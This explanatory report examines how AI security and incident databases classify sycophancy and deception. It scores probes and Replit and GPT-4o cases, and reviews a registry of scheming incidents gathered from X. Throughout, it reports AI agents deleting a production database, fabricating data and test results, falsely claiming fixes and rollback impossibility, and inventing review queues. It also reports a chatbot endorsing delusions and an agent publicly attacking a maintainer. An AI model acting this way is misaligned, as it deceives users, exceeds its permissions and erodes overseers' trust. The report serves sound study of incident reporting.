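- 39 use probes for invented software packages, in seven programming languages or package collections.
- 6 use a probe for quack medicine.

The package probes look for an error that ATLAS and OWASP also list. The other three kinds are more relevant to sycophancy and deception.

### How garak scores a false claim

The probe misleading.FalseAssertion is the closest thing in AVID to a test for sycophancy. According to garak's documentation, it sends a model false statements and checks whether the model refutes them, contradicts them or replies with a safety message. Its stated goal is to "make the model expand on a false assertion", and a model that does so fails.

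Report AVID-2026-R0188, dated February 20 (AVID, 2026), gives the results for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The scanner collected 150 replies and ran four detectors on them. The main detector, which uses a model to judge whether a reply refutes the claim, gave Kimi-K2 a score of 75.3 (113 of the 150 replies).

It isn't clear whether this result is good or bad, because a note above the results describes the numbers as failures but the column heading is "Passed". The heading is probably right, since the report marks a score of 0.7 in red and other AVID reports mark scores above 80 in green. If so, Kimi-K2 refuted about three-quarters of the false claims and failed to refute the rest. If the note is right, it refuted only about a quarter, so anyone who reuses the figure should check which is meant.

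The score also depends heavily on the detector. One looks for keywords, and another uses natural language inference to decide whether the reply contradicts the claim. AVID published results for Mistral Small on March 10, 2026, and for Liquid AI's LFM2 on March 16. The figures below are the percentages of replies that passed.

| Model | Main detector | Contradiction | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 75.3% | 46.0% | 44.7% |
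| Mistral Small | 82.0% | 36.7% | 81.3% |
| LFM2 | 64.7% | 22.0% | 51.3% |

Kimi-K2 does best of the three models on the contradiction detector and worst on the keyword detector, perhaps because it tends to refute claims in words that aren't on the keyword list. Which model appears to resist false claims best therefore depends on the detector. For Mistral Small, the results from two detectors differ by a factor of more than two on the same 150 replies.

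The fourth detector checks for a safety message, which appeared in at most one reply per model. This low score isn't alarming, because a model can correct a false claim without refusing to discuss it.

If the 150 replies were independent, the margin of error on Kimi-K2's main score would be about seven percentage points either way. With a margin that large, the difference between Kimi-K2 and Mistral Small is inconclusive, but LFM2 still seems worse than Mistral Small. These measurements of a tendency are imperfect, but they include a rate, a sample size and a named model, which is more than OpenAI published about the GPT-4o update.

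AVID files the report under Performance, Accuracy (P0204) and Evaluation (L05). The scanner's developers attach the same Accuracy code to the probe in garak's documentation, so they had probably settled the classification before anyone tested Kimi-K2. The Evaluation code seems to record only that someone found the problem by testing. A tendency to accept false claims presumably comes from training, but the lifecycle code doesn't reflect that.

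The developers also tag the probe as hallucination and as "owasp:llm09", without the year that would show which OWASP entry they mean.

### What a test for sycophancy would add

The grid by Ye and colleagues has a cell for leaving a flawed premise uncorrected, which is the failure that the FalseAssertion probe tests for. AVID therefore has some material relevant to sycophancy, although the probe can't distinguish sycophancy from ignorance.

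A test for sycophancy varies the user's stated view and keeps the question the same. For example, a tester might ask a model whether antibiotics cure the flu, then ask again while claiming to be sure that they do. If only the second answer is wrong, the user's opinion caused the error, whereas two wrong answers mean the model lacks the correct information.

Suppose two models each agree with 25% of false claims, but one also gets 24% of the neutral questions wrong and the other only 3%. Both would get the same FalseAssertion score, even though the first model's errors come mostly from missing knowledge and the second's mostly from agreeing with claims despite having the correct information. Adding a source of verified facts might help the first model but would do little for the second.

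The probe also scores only the reply to the false claim. It doesn't test whether a model that first answered correctly would change its answer when the user insisted, which is the form of sycophancy researchers have studied most. And because every claim in the probe is false, it can't measure flattery or emotional validation, where there may be no false claim to correct.

GraphConnectivity is less related to sycophancy but bears on deception, since it tests for confident false statements. In report AVID-2026-R0202, AVID (2026) gives Kimi-K2 a score of 100 out of 100 on questions about impossible flight routes. The confusing label matters even more here, because if the numbers count failures, the model failed every time. The detector's name, DontStartYes, suggests that it checks only whether the reply begins with "yes". A model that opened with "Let me look at the connections" and then invented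 a route would presumably pass.

Even a perfect detector would show only that the model made false statements. One way to look for strategic deception would be to ask the same routing question with and without an incentive to say yes, but this probe includes only the version without the incentive.

The quack medicine results show how little data some of the measurements are based on. In report AVID-2026-R0595, AVID (2026) lists LFM2 as passing 1 test out of 1, for a score of 100. A model that gave misleading health advice half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single test. AVID still classifies the report as a measurement, the same type as the reports based on 150 replies.

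### Other routes into the database

Most of AVID's reports come from tools and outside lists. According to Majumdar, the 2026 release includes CVE records from a digest of AI security news and a tracker for the OpenClaw agent, scan results from garak, Inspect and the jailbreak program 0DIN, and crowdsourced reports from Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard. Most of these sources are security companies or security tools. AVID's software kit, avidtools, has connectors that convert such material, including ATLAS case studies and entries from the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, into AVID records.

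AVID is most likely to receive results on model behavior through its connector for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute that isn't limited to attacks. None of the 30 reports from Inspect so far measures sycophancy or deception. Seven cover BBQ and BOLD, which test for social bias. Twelve cover WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and four cover AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The other seven cover cybersecurity tests of prompt injection and the misuse of code interpreters.

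The bias reports are still a useful precedent. Bias is a propensity flaw, which can appear without an attacker, and the most recent bias reports date from March 2026, so AVID has not stopped recording this kind of behavior.

Giskard, a company that makes testing tools, offers another way to report problems to AVID. Its scanner can test for sycophancy, and Giskard's *AVID* explains that scan results show the relevant AVID categories by default. A user can export a scan with a single command as a set of AVID reports, one for each problem. Giskard also has a tutorial on turning the results of a hallucination scan into reports for submission to AVID, and a user could submit sycophancy findings the same way. No title in the March listing mentions Giskard.

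The easiest route is Majumdar's favorite connector, which drafts a report from the information on a web page. In principle, anyone could give it the address of OpenAI's post on the GPT-4o update and have a draft within minutes. The draft would need checking, as the OECD monitor's AI-generated entry on Replit did. It would also have to be filed as an issue or an advisory, because OpenAI gave no rate.

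### Categories or supply

AVID has gaps in its categories, but sycophancy seems to be missing mainly because of a shortage of reports. AVID's rules don't exclude it. The definition of a report covers it, the measurement type suits it, and the Accuracy label is usable, if imprecise, for factual sycophancy. AVID has applied that label to six models' responses to false claims, without any dispute over whether accepting a false claim is a vulnerability.

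AVID's contents depend largely on what the scanners test. One complete garak scan of a model added 88 reports. If garak had included a probe that varied the user's opinion, AVID would probably have had six reports on sycophancy by March, without anyone at AVID having to decide to include the subject. The same applies to deception, although a good test for strategic deception is harder to write and to score automatically.

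The categories would matter more once AVID received sycophancy reports. Suppose a tester submitted sycophancy results for the same six models and gave them all the Accuracy code. The false-assertion and flight-routing reports have the same code, so a developer who filtered by it couldn't tell which models give in to users and which don't know the answer. The developer could still search the titles and descriptions, which is manageable for six reports but much less so for six hundred. A report on flattery or emotional validation would be hard to classify, since none of the Performance codes fits it well.

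## How do AI incident databases classify sycophancy and deception?

An incident doesn't need an attacker, because it is defined by what happened and not by intent. A driverless car that injures a pedestrian counts, and so does a chatbot that talks a user into a harmful decision. Incident databases therefore avoid the problem that keeps ordinary sycophancy out of ATLAS and makes a CVE number unlikely. However, they usually don't record a tendency until it has visibly hurt someone.

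Suppose a chatbot agrees with one in ten users who say they want to stop taking their medication. A tester could measure this rate before release, but an incident database would normally have nothing to record until a user fell ill and somebody reported it. The record would then describe that user's case without showing how often the chatbot agrees.

News coverage narrows the record further. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that incident databases draw heavily on news reports, which favor events that are novel or emotive, center on a person, or involve measurable harm such as a death. They mention a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs and linking the conversations to a murder-suicide. If the allegation is true, the chatbot had probably agreed with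 other paranoid users before, but this case became news only after the deaths and a court filing.

The AI Incident Database also accepts reports of hazards, so a tester could submit a model's measured tendency toward sycophancy or deception before anyone was hurt. The submission form doesn't ask for a category, according to Longpre and colleagues. Annotators add labels later, using taxonomies from several organizations.

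### CSET's harm labels and GMF's failure causes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, created a taxonomy that mainly classifies harm. It separates tangible from intangible harms, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Its categories include harm to physical health, human rights violations and financial loss. The first version also rated severity. As defined in the AI Incident Database, "negligible" harm is a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy, while "moderate" harm includes injuries and material damage to people's financial or social interests.

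These labels can record the harm that sycophancy or deception caused, but not which of the two caused it. If a user loses her savings because a chatbot praised her business plan, the harm is a financial loss, as it would be if a bank's faulty software had emptied her account. An annotator might be able to use the category for harm that may occur to record a tendency that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but would still have to specify the expected harm.

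CSET's first version also included a limited set of causes, such as a robustness failure. Pittaras and McGregor set out to cover causes in more detail in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Both work at the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy labels what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault probably led to the harm.

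In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was translation, its methods included a neural network, and the probable causes of the failure were limited training data and a biased data distribution. Press reports rarely give such technical detail, so annotators also draw on similar incidents and their own expertise. They mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable), and attach the passage that supports it.

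The copy of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page from July 9, 2026 gives the failure causes that annotators have used most. Four of them come closest to misaligned behavior:

- Misinformation Generation Hazard (known in 36 incidents) is the best match for false statements, including a sycophantic answer to a factual question.
- Generalization Failure (known in 68, potential in 24) could describe a model that behaves well in training and tests but badly in use.
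- Distributional Bias (known in 39, potential in 25) could describe a set of user ratings in which agreeable answers are overrepresented.
- Lack of Transparency (known in 42) is about how hard it is to see why a system acted as it did, which makes deception harder to detect but isn't deception.

None of these mentions sycophancy or deception. However, Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF with open tags, so annotators can create a label when they need one. An annotator who found a clear case of sycophancy could have added that label. In the early work, creating labels for an incident took 20 to 30 minutes, while using existing ones took three to five.

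The "potential" marker would be useful for deception, because press reports seldom contain the evidence that Shi and colleagues require before calling deception strategic. An annotator could record deception as a probable cause without claiming to know. Slightly more than half of the early GMF annotations were only potential.

But GMF's labels mostly describe older kinds of AI. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). The list of common causes grew out of those incidents, so misclassified images and unrepresentative data have shaped it more than flattery has.

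### The MIT causal taxonomy

The third set of labels comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, which collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them with two taxonomies, one for causes and one for subject areas. The AI Incident Database applies both taxonomies to real incidents.

The causal taxonomy has three variables:

- Entity is the main cause of the risk: the AI, a human, or something else.
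- Intent is "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it was unexpected.
- Timing is before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" value for unclear cases. Sycophancy that emerges from training and misleads users would usually count as unintentional and post-deployment, but the entity is less certain. An annotator could choose "AI" because the chatbot gave the answer, or "human" because that definition includes people who choose poor training data, and a developer who rewarded agreeable answers did something similar.

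For deception, the intent variable seems able to separate mistakes from deliberate falsehoods, which OWASP's Misinformation entry and AVID's Accuracy code cannot do. An invented citation would be coded "AI, unintentional", and a lie in pursuit of a goal would be coded "AI, intentional".

In practice, very few of the incidents labeled both "AI" and "intentional" in the AI Incident Database can be cases of a model scheming, as the subdomain counts below show. The July 22, 2026 copy of the database's *MIT* page lists 988 incidents, 699 with AI as the entity, 281 with humans and 8 with other. Annotators labeled 416 of the 988 intentional. At least 127 of those must also be labeled "AI", because the human and other groups total only 289. Incidents can get both labels without scheming, probably because the definition counts an AI that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive as intentional,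 so the goal may belong to a person.

Readers can learn even less about a propensity from the timing field. Annotators classified 958 of the 988 incidents as post-deployment, as expected in a database of real events. A tendency that began in training but caused harm after deployment gets the same value as a fault that first arose in use. AVID's lifecycle codes can, in principle, record both stages.

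### The MIT domain taxonomy

The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 23 subdomains in the AI Incident Database. MIT's current version has 24 subdomains because it adds one for risks from interactions among AI agents. The subdomains below matter most for sycophancy and deception. Some counts are upper limits because the incident database lists only the five most common subdomains. These limits assume that each incident has one domain and one subdomain.

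| Subdomain | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI systems inadvertently produce or spread incorrect or deceptive information, which can give users false beliefs and undermine their autonomy | 105 |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI systems, rely on them or treat them as human, and become dependent, form inappropriate relationships or come to harm in critical situations | At most 40, including everything else in domains 5 and 6 |
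| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Behavior that goes against ethical standards or against what people want or value, especially designers and users | At most 8, including 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI systems develop or obtain capabilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deception, persuasion or cyberattack | At most 8, including 7.1, 7.4 and 7.5 |
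| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI systems fail to perform reliably under varying conditions | 253 |

No subdomain mentions sycophancy, but several could include it. Agreement with a factual error fits subdomain 3.1, with the same limits as OWASP's Misinformation entry. Emotional dependence on a flattering chatbot fits 5.1, which, like OWASP's old Overreliance entry, describes the user's behavior. Exposure to toxic content (1.2) covers unsafe content that gives advice or encourages action, so it could include a chatbot that urges an angry user to do something rash. This is useful because OWASP's and AVID's categories barely cover such replies. Damage to shared reality (3.2) covers personalized misinformation that shows people only what matches their beliefs. This describes fairly well what widespread sycophancy might do to a society, though at most four incidents have the label.

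The most interesting candidate is 7.1. Its definition says people may introduce misaligned behavior during development, for example through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A model that learned to flatter because users rate flattery highly could qualify even if it has no goal of its own in the everyday sense. An annotator who read only the title would probably not consider 7.1 for such a model.

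The definitions of subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 both mention deception, but neither category is specifically for deception. Under 7.1, it is one of the means a misaligned system may use to seek power, copy itself or achieve other goals, which covers strategic deception reasonably well. (In the incident database's version, misaligned behavior may result in an AI using capabilities such as deception, whereas in MIT's current text the behavior may result from that use.) Subdomain 7.2 is about the capability and requires a potential for mass harm, so a false report about one company's software tests would hardly belong there. If the report was an honest error, it fits 3.1, which covers information that a system spreads inadvertently.

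The MIT taxonomies therefore cover both behaviors indirectly. They cover deception better, because an annotator with good evidence of a strategic lie has an obvious category for it.

### What the counts include

Domain 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations, has 261 incidents, second only to malicious actors and misuse with 283. Misinformation (domain 3) has 109. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, 253 are in 7.3, the subdomain for systems that don't work reliably. That leaves eight for 7.1, 7.2 and the subdomains on transparency and AI welfare, so the domain's large total doesn't mean that the database holds hundreds of cases of AI systems acting against people's wishes.

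The low number doesn't show that misaligned behavior is rare. When an agent deletes files against instructions, an annotator has to decide whether it was unable to follow them or was pursuing a different goal, and a newspaper article seldom includes enough detail to tell. Lack of capability is the safer label because it makes no claim about the system's goals. If annotators usually reason this way, 7.3 will include some misaligned behavior that can't be distinguished by label from capability failures.

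The 988 incidents with MIT labels are roughly three-fifths of the database. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The MIT counts were the same on August 12 as on July 22, so the labeling doesn't keep pace with new incidents. CSET's labels covered 214 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared in 2024. That paper presents CSET's framework as an illustration of what annotation can do, not as a solution to the database's own annotation problems. Researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labeled GMF's first 41 incidents, which were 12.4% of the database at the time.

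It is less clear who applied the MIT labels. The database's MIT page opens with a description of GMF and credits GMF's two maintainers, apparently because someone reused the text. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database labeled as fraud and scams rose from 105 to 193, and the number labeled as false or misleading information rose from 88 to 105, while the number under 7.3 rose only from 252 to 253. Either nearly all the newly labeled incidents involved people misusing AI, or annotators had become less willing to use 7.3.

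MIT also runs a tracker that uses language models to classify the database's incidents along five taxonomies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert human reviewers to test whether models could classify as consistently as people. Automatic labeling could fill the gap in coverage, but it wouldn't supply evidence that the news reports lack. A model that reads "the AI lied" in a headline may be no better than a person at deciding whether the AI did lie.

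The AI Incident Database could add a taxonomy of sycophancy and deception to these. Its published principles for judging proposals require a taxonomy to directly address the failures or hazards of AI systems. This one would seem to meet that requirement, though it would also have to satisfy the other principles.

### The OECD and AIAAIC

The OECD adopted definitions of AI incidents in May 2024. According to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and an AI disaster has effects on the scale of a society.

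The word "indirectly" lets the definition cover sycophancy, where the user usually takes the harmful step after the chatbot has encouraged it. The definition also covers harm from use, not just malfunction, so an annotator doesn't have to decide whether a flattering model was broken. But a lie that nobody acts on isn't an incident under this definition, even if an investigator could clearly show that the model meant to mislead.

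Longpre and colleagues found that the OECD's reporting form has 29 fields, seven of them required, and collects more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems they surveyed. The form's labels, however, describe harms. AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, also has a harm taxonomy, but its form has only ten fields and doesn't include a taxonomy for reporters to choose from. Both schemes label what happened to people, so they would classify sycophancy and deception by their effects, as CSET's scheme does.

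The OECD also has a monitor, separate from the form, that gathers events automatically from news articles. In early October 2026 it listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. This method can record a tendency as a single event. When newspapers covered the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues in March 2026, the monitor created one record, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). That record covers nearly 700 cases of ignored instructions, evaded safeguards and deception, but it would count the same as a record of a single arrest.

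### A registry built from screenshots

Shaffer Shane and colleagues built their own collection because they thought conventional databases were missing scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their broader category, "scheming-related" behavior, requires only covertness or a misaligned goal, so it includes an agent that openly ignores an instruction.

The researchers searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including screenshots, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means the post has a transcript or screenshot and mundane explanations are less plausible than a scheming-related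 one. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or higher | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, was for an incident in which an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

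This registry does have a category for deception, called "strategic deception", which means misleading a person or another agent with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal. In most of the examples, the AI pretends to do work. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. Another agent repeatedly said it had fixed a bug, then invented data to make the fix look real. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

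That last explanation sounds very much like sycophancy, which isn't among the ten behaviors the study lists. If the explanation is accurate, the agent deceived the user to please him, and a taxonomy with only one of the two categories would miss part of what happened. It may not be accurate, though, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise caution about incidents that rest mainly on a model's written reasoning.

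The scoring rules also remove some cases of sycophancy, because they require the model to exclude or heavily penalize posts in which the user seems paranoid or conspiratorial. This is sensible for detecting whether an AI is scheming, but these users are among the people an agreeable chatbot can hurt most. The filter is imperfect, since the dataset still includes a case of ChatGPT reinforcing paranoid delusions.

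### Whether user posts are good evidence

Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise most of the objections to their own method. A user can fake a screenshot, leave out the instructions that produced the behavior, or mistake an ordinary error for a lie. Links to shared conversations are harder to fake, but they don't capture much of what agents do outside a chat window. The scoring rules require the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. The researchers compare the result to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of them may still be a useful warning.

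To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. Claude's result is good but probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose Claude as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts. Another concern is that many of the incidents involve Claude.

The study also makes errors when merging duplicates. It correctly merged 112 posts about a viral story of deleted emails into one incident, but it counted five posts about Replit as five incidents. Two of those posts describe the deletion of the same production database, which held more than 1,200 executive records, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of mistakes by several agents. The deleted database also appears to be Jason Lemkin's, which was deleted in July 2025, three months before the study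 period began. A few such errors hardly matter in a total of 698 incidents, but they show that the study dates incidents by when they were posted, which may not be when they happened.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in talk about scheming doesn't explain the difference. But several new coding models and the agent framework OpenClaw came out during those months. If five times as many people had given agents access to their files, the count could have risen this much without any model becoming more likely to misbehave. The study has no figure for the interactions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show whether models misbehaved more often or were just used more.

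Later figures add to the doubt about the trend. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, apparently the successor to this prototype, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June. That is about the same as the 319 in the month to March 12. If the two counts are comparable, the number fell by roughly half between March and June before recovering in July.

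The hardest objection to answer is that the behavior may not have been scheming. The researchers concede that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the deleted databases and outages, and that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any single incident. Their collection therefore seems most useful as a source of cases to investigate, and as evidence that users do encounter behavior that resembles what laboratories have reported.

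The study probably also captures much less sycophancy than deception about work. People who post on X about AI are often programmers, who notice when an agent claims to have saved a file that isn't there. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their source underrepresents consumer chatbots, which is where people ask for advice about their health and relationships. Even so, they found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they identified.

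METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). METR found elements of both in 25 of the 44. With separate scores, an incident can rate high on deception but low on overreach, a difference that a single severity rating would hide. Sycophancy would rarely qualify for this registry, because a flattering answer is usually what the user wanted.

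## How do the same two cases come out under each scheme?

Two incident databases have recorded the Replit case, so some of its labels come from actual records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* uses only MIT's taxonomies. It files the case under 7.3, Lack of capability or robustness, and codes it as caused by the AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The page marks this incident's labels as machine-classified. The OECD's monitor labels the harm as economic or property damage and reputational damage, with a business as the affected party.

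Every other placement in the table, including all of those for the GPT-4o update, is this report's own judgment. The coverage ratings for Replit refer only to the agent's false reports. Some schemes cover the deletion much better.

| Scheme | Case | Nearest category | Coverage | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE/CWE | GPT-4o | None | None | The whole behavior |
| CVE/CWE | Replit | A weakness in how the product separates test data from live data | None | The fake data, the misreported test and the false statement about the rollback |
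| ATLAS 2026.07 | GPT-4o | Training Data Poisoning | None | The label would imply an attacker, and there was none |
| ATLAS 2026.07 | Replit | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | None | The false reports; the label would also imply an attacker |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | GPT-4o | Misinformation | Indirect | Flattery, encouragement and the reason for the errors |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Replit | Misinformation (Excessive Agency for the deletion) | Indirect | Whether the agent was mistaken or lying |
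| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | GPT-4o | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | The list is for agents, and most people used GPT-4o to talk |
| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Replit | Rogue Agents | Indirect | False reports by agents that stay within their scope |
| OWASP agentic guide, February 2025 | Replit | T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | Direct | Little, if the agent was pursuing an objective |
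| AVID | GPT-4o | Accuracy (P0204) | Indirect | Flattery, encouragement and whether the model had the right answer |
| AVID | Replit | Accuracy (P0204) | Indirect | Whether the agent was mistaken or lying |
| GMF | GPT-4o | Misinformation Generation Hazard | Indirect | Replies that contain nothing false |
| GMF | Replit | Misinformation Generation Hazard | Indirect | Whether the agent was mistaken or lying |
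| MIT | GPT-4o | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Indirect | The flattery; the title also suggests that the model had goals of its own |
| MIT | Replit | 7.3, Lack of capability or robustness (real label) | Indirect | The false reports |

Annotators can create new tags in GMF, which could improve both GMF rows. The hardest decisions were the two MIT rows and how to treat harmless-looking replies under Misinformation.

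### Sycophancy without a false sentence

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated GPT-4o as "endorsing harmful and delusional statements". Endorsing a harmful statement gets a different label from endorsing a delusional one. If a user believes his neighbors can read his thoughts and the model agrees, the model has asserted something false. OWASP's Misinformation entry, AVID's Accuracy code, GMF's Misinformation Generation Hazard and MIT's subdomain 3.1 all cover that reply.

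But a model can endorse a harmful plan without asserting anything false. Suppose a user writes that he is going to stop taking his medication tonight and asks for encouragement. The model replies, "It takes courage to choose your own path. Trust yourself." This reply contains no claim for an annotator to check, although it may be the more dangerous of the two.

Most of the categories that covered the delusion don't cover the reply. It contains nothing false, so AVID's Accuracy code and GMF's label don't apply. OWASP's 2026 entry includes incomplete output, and the reply is arguably incomplete because it leaves out the risks of stopping suddenly. But nearly every short answer leaves something out, and the OWASP label would describe the missing warning rather than the encouragement.

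MIT's taxonomy still covers the medication reply, but in a different domain. Subdomain 1.2, which includes encouraging action, is under Discrimination and toxicity, alongside hate speech and profanity. A researcher who searched the Misinformation domain for chatbots that gave in to their users would find the delusion case but not the medication case.

This makes the GPT-4o update hard to classify as a single event, since it produced replies of both kinds. Among the replies OpenAI describes, those validating doubts may involve false claims, while those urging impulsive actions often don't. An annotator who can assign the event only one subdomain has to decide which replies represent it.

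The table uses 7.1 because that definition can cover all of the replies based on what caused them. This relies on OpenAI's own early explanation that its reward signals were to blame. An automatic classifier working from press coverage would probably assign a different category, perhaps 7.3, as it did for Replit.

### Whether Replit's agent meant to mislead

The actual labels for Replit, 7.3 and "unintentional", fit the Replit chief executive's explanation that the agent lacked the right documentation. An annotator who believed instead that the agent said a rollback was impossible in order to hide something would naturally choose 7.1 and "intentional", even though the database, the deletion and the agent's messages to Lemkin would be the same.

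The records are inconsistent about whether the agent meant to deceive. The AI Incident Database describes the agent as having "incorrectly claimed" that a rollback was impossible, which is neutral about motive, but three of the five press reports on the same page have headlines accusing it of lying or telling fibs. The OECD monitor's summary describes the agent as fabricating data "to cover up the error", but a few lines later the monitor attributes the harm to a malfunction. Since only a cover-up implies a purpose, a reader could use this record to support either label.

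The order of events also counts against the OECD's summary. Lemkin was already complaining about fake data on July 17, before the database disappeared, so that data can't have been meant to hide the deletion. (It may have hidden earlier bugs, as Lemkin thought.)

Intent also matters under OWASP's agentic documents, where T7 directly covers Replit's agent only if the falsehoods served one of the agent's objectives. Beliefs about the agent's motive don't change the placement under CVE, ATLAS, AVID or OWASP's LLM list. This lets two annotators who disagree about whether the agent lied still agree on AVID's Accuracy code, but it also means that nobody can use that code to find lies.

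Based on the public evidence, "unintentional" seems the safer value for intent. Subdomain 7.3 is harder to defend for the false reports, because 3.1 would fit them better even if they were unintentional. The classifier seems to have labeled the deletion, the most dramatic part of the story. Labeling the deletion 7.3 and the reports 3.1 would record much more of what happened without taking a position on intent.

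### How FLARE-AI collects and labels reports

Labels can also change when a report moves from one organization to another. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. This open-source form lets anyone describe a problem once and send the report to developers, security agencies and databases. For now it is a demo, and only a few organizations receive its reports directly.

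Longpre and colleagues based the design on their survey of 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others belong to the coordination center CERT/CC, the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, MITRE, AVID, Mozilla's 0DIN program, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accept anonymous reports.

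What reporters have to classify also differs between systems. Only three of the 12 have a taxonomy of flaws, and all three are developers' security forms. Most of the rest classify harms, impacts on systems or attackers' tactics, and three have no taxonomy. OpenAI's form for reporting content classifies harms, while its form for security researchers classifies flaws. Someone reporting GPT-4o's flattery to OpenAI would therefore decide whether to label it as a harm or a flaw by choosing a form, probably without knowing it.

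The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, followed by nine from AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. The resulting form has six required fields and an optional path with up to 30.

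FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. It starts with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused an incident of harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A yes to the question about abuse material stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

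The team wanted to take its labels from taxonomies that people already recognize and whose owners update them often. It based the flaw types on OWASP's Top 10 lists and the harm types on AIAAIC's taxonomy, which includes physical, psychological, economic, environmental and reputational harm. The paper doesn't print the form's list of flaw types, so what follows assumes the form uses only OWASP's categories.

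### A sycophancy report in FLARE-AI

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot encourages simulated users to stop their medication in 60 of 500 conversations. Nobody has been hurt, so she answers no to the question about harm. The question about bad intent is harder because the answer depends on which users she considers. If she thinks of a dishonest customer who talks an agreeable chatbot into a refund, she should answer yes, and her report presumably becomes a vulnerability report. If she thinks only of patients, she answers no and it becomes a hazard report. If a real patient were injured, it would become one of the two incident types, so the same tendency could be recorded as any of the four report types.

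A tester who answers yes to the question about bad intent also gets questions about an attacker. Longpre and colleagues' sample report has fields for the attacker's resources and objectives, which the tester would have to invent.

Other parts of the form suit her finding well. She can enter the 60 in 500 in an optional field for statistical validation, which most incident databases lack. In another section, she can select the factors responsible, including training data, feedback mechanisms and system prompts. Feedback would have been a good answer for GPT-4o, if OpenAI's account is right. But an outsider could hardly have known that in April 2025, and researchers in the consultation made the same objection about closed systems in general.

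The form also suggests policies the model may have violated, taken from terms of service and acceptable use policies. Those documents mostly cover what users may do. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is in its Model Spec, so the tester might have to find and cite it herself.

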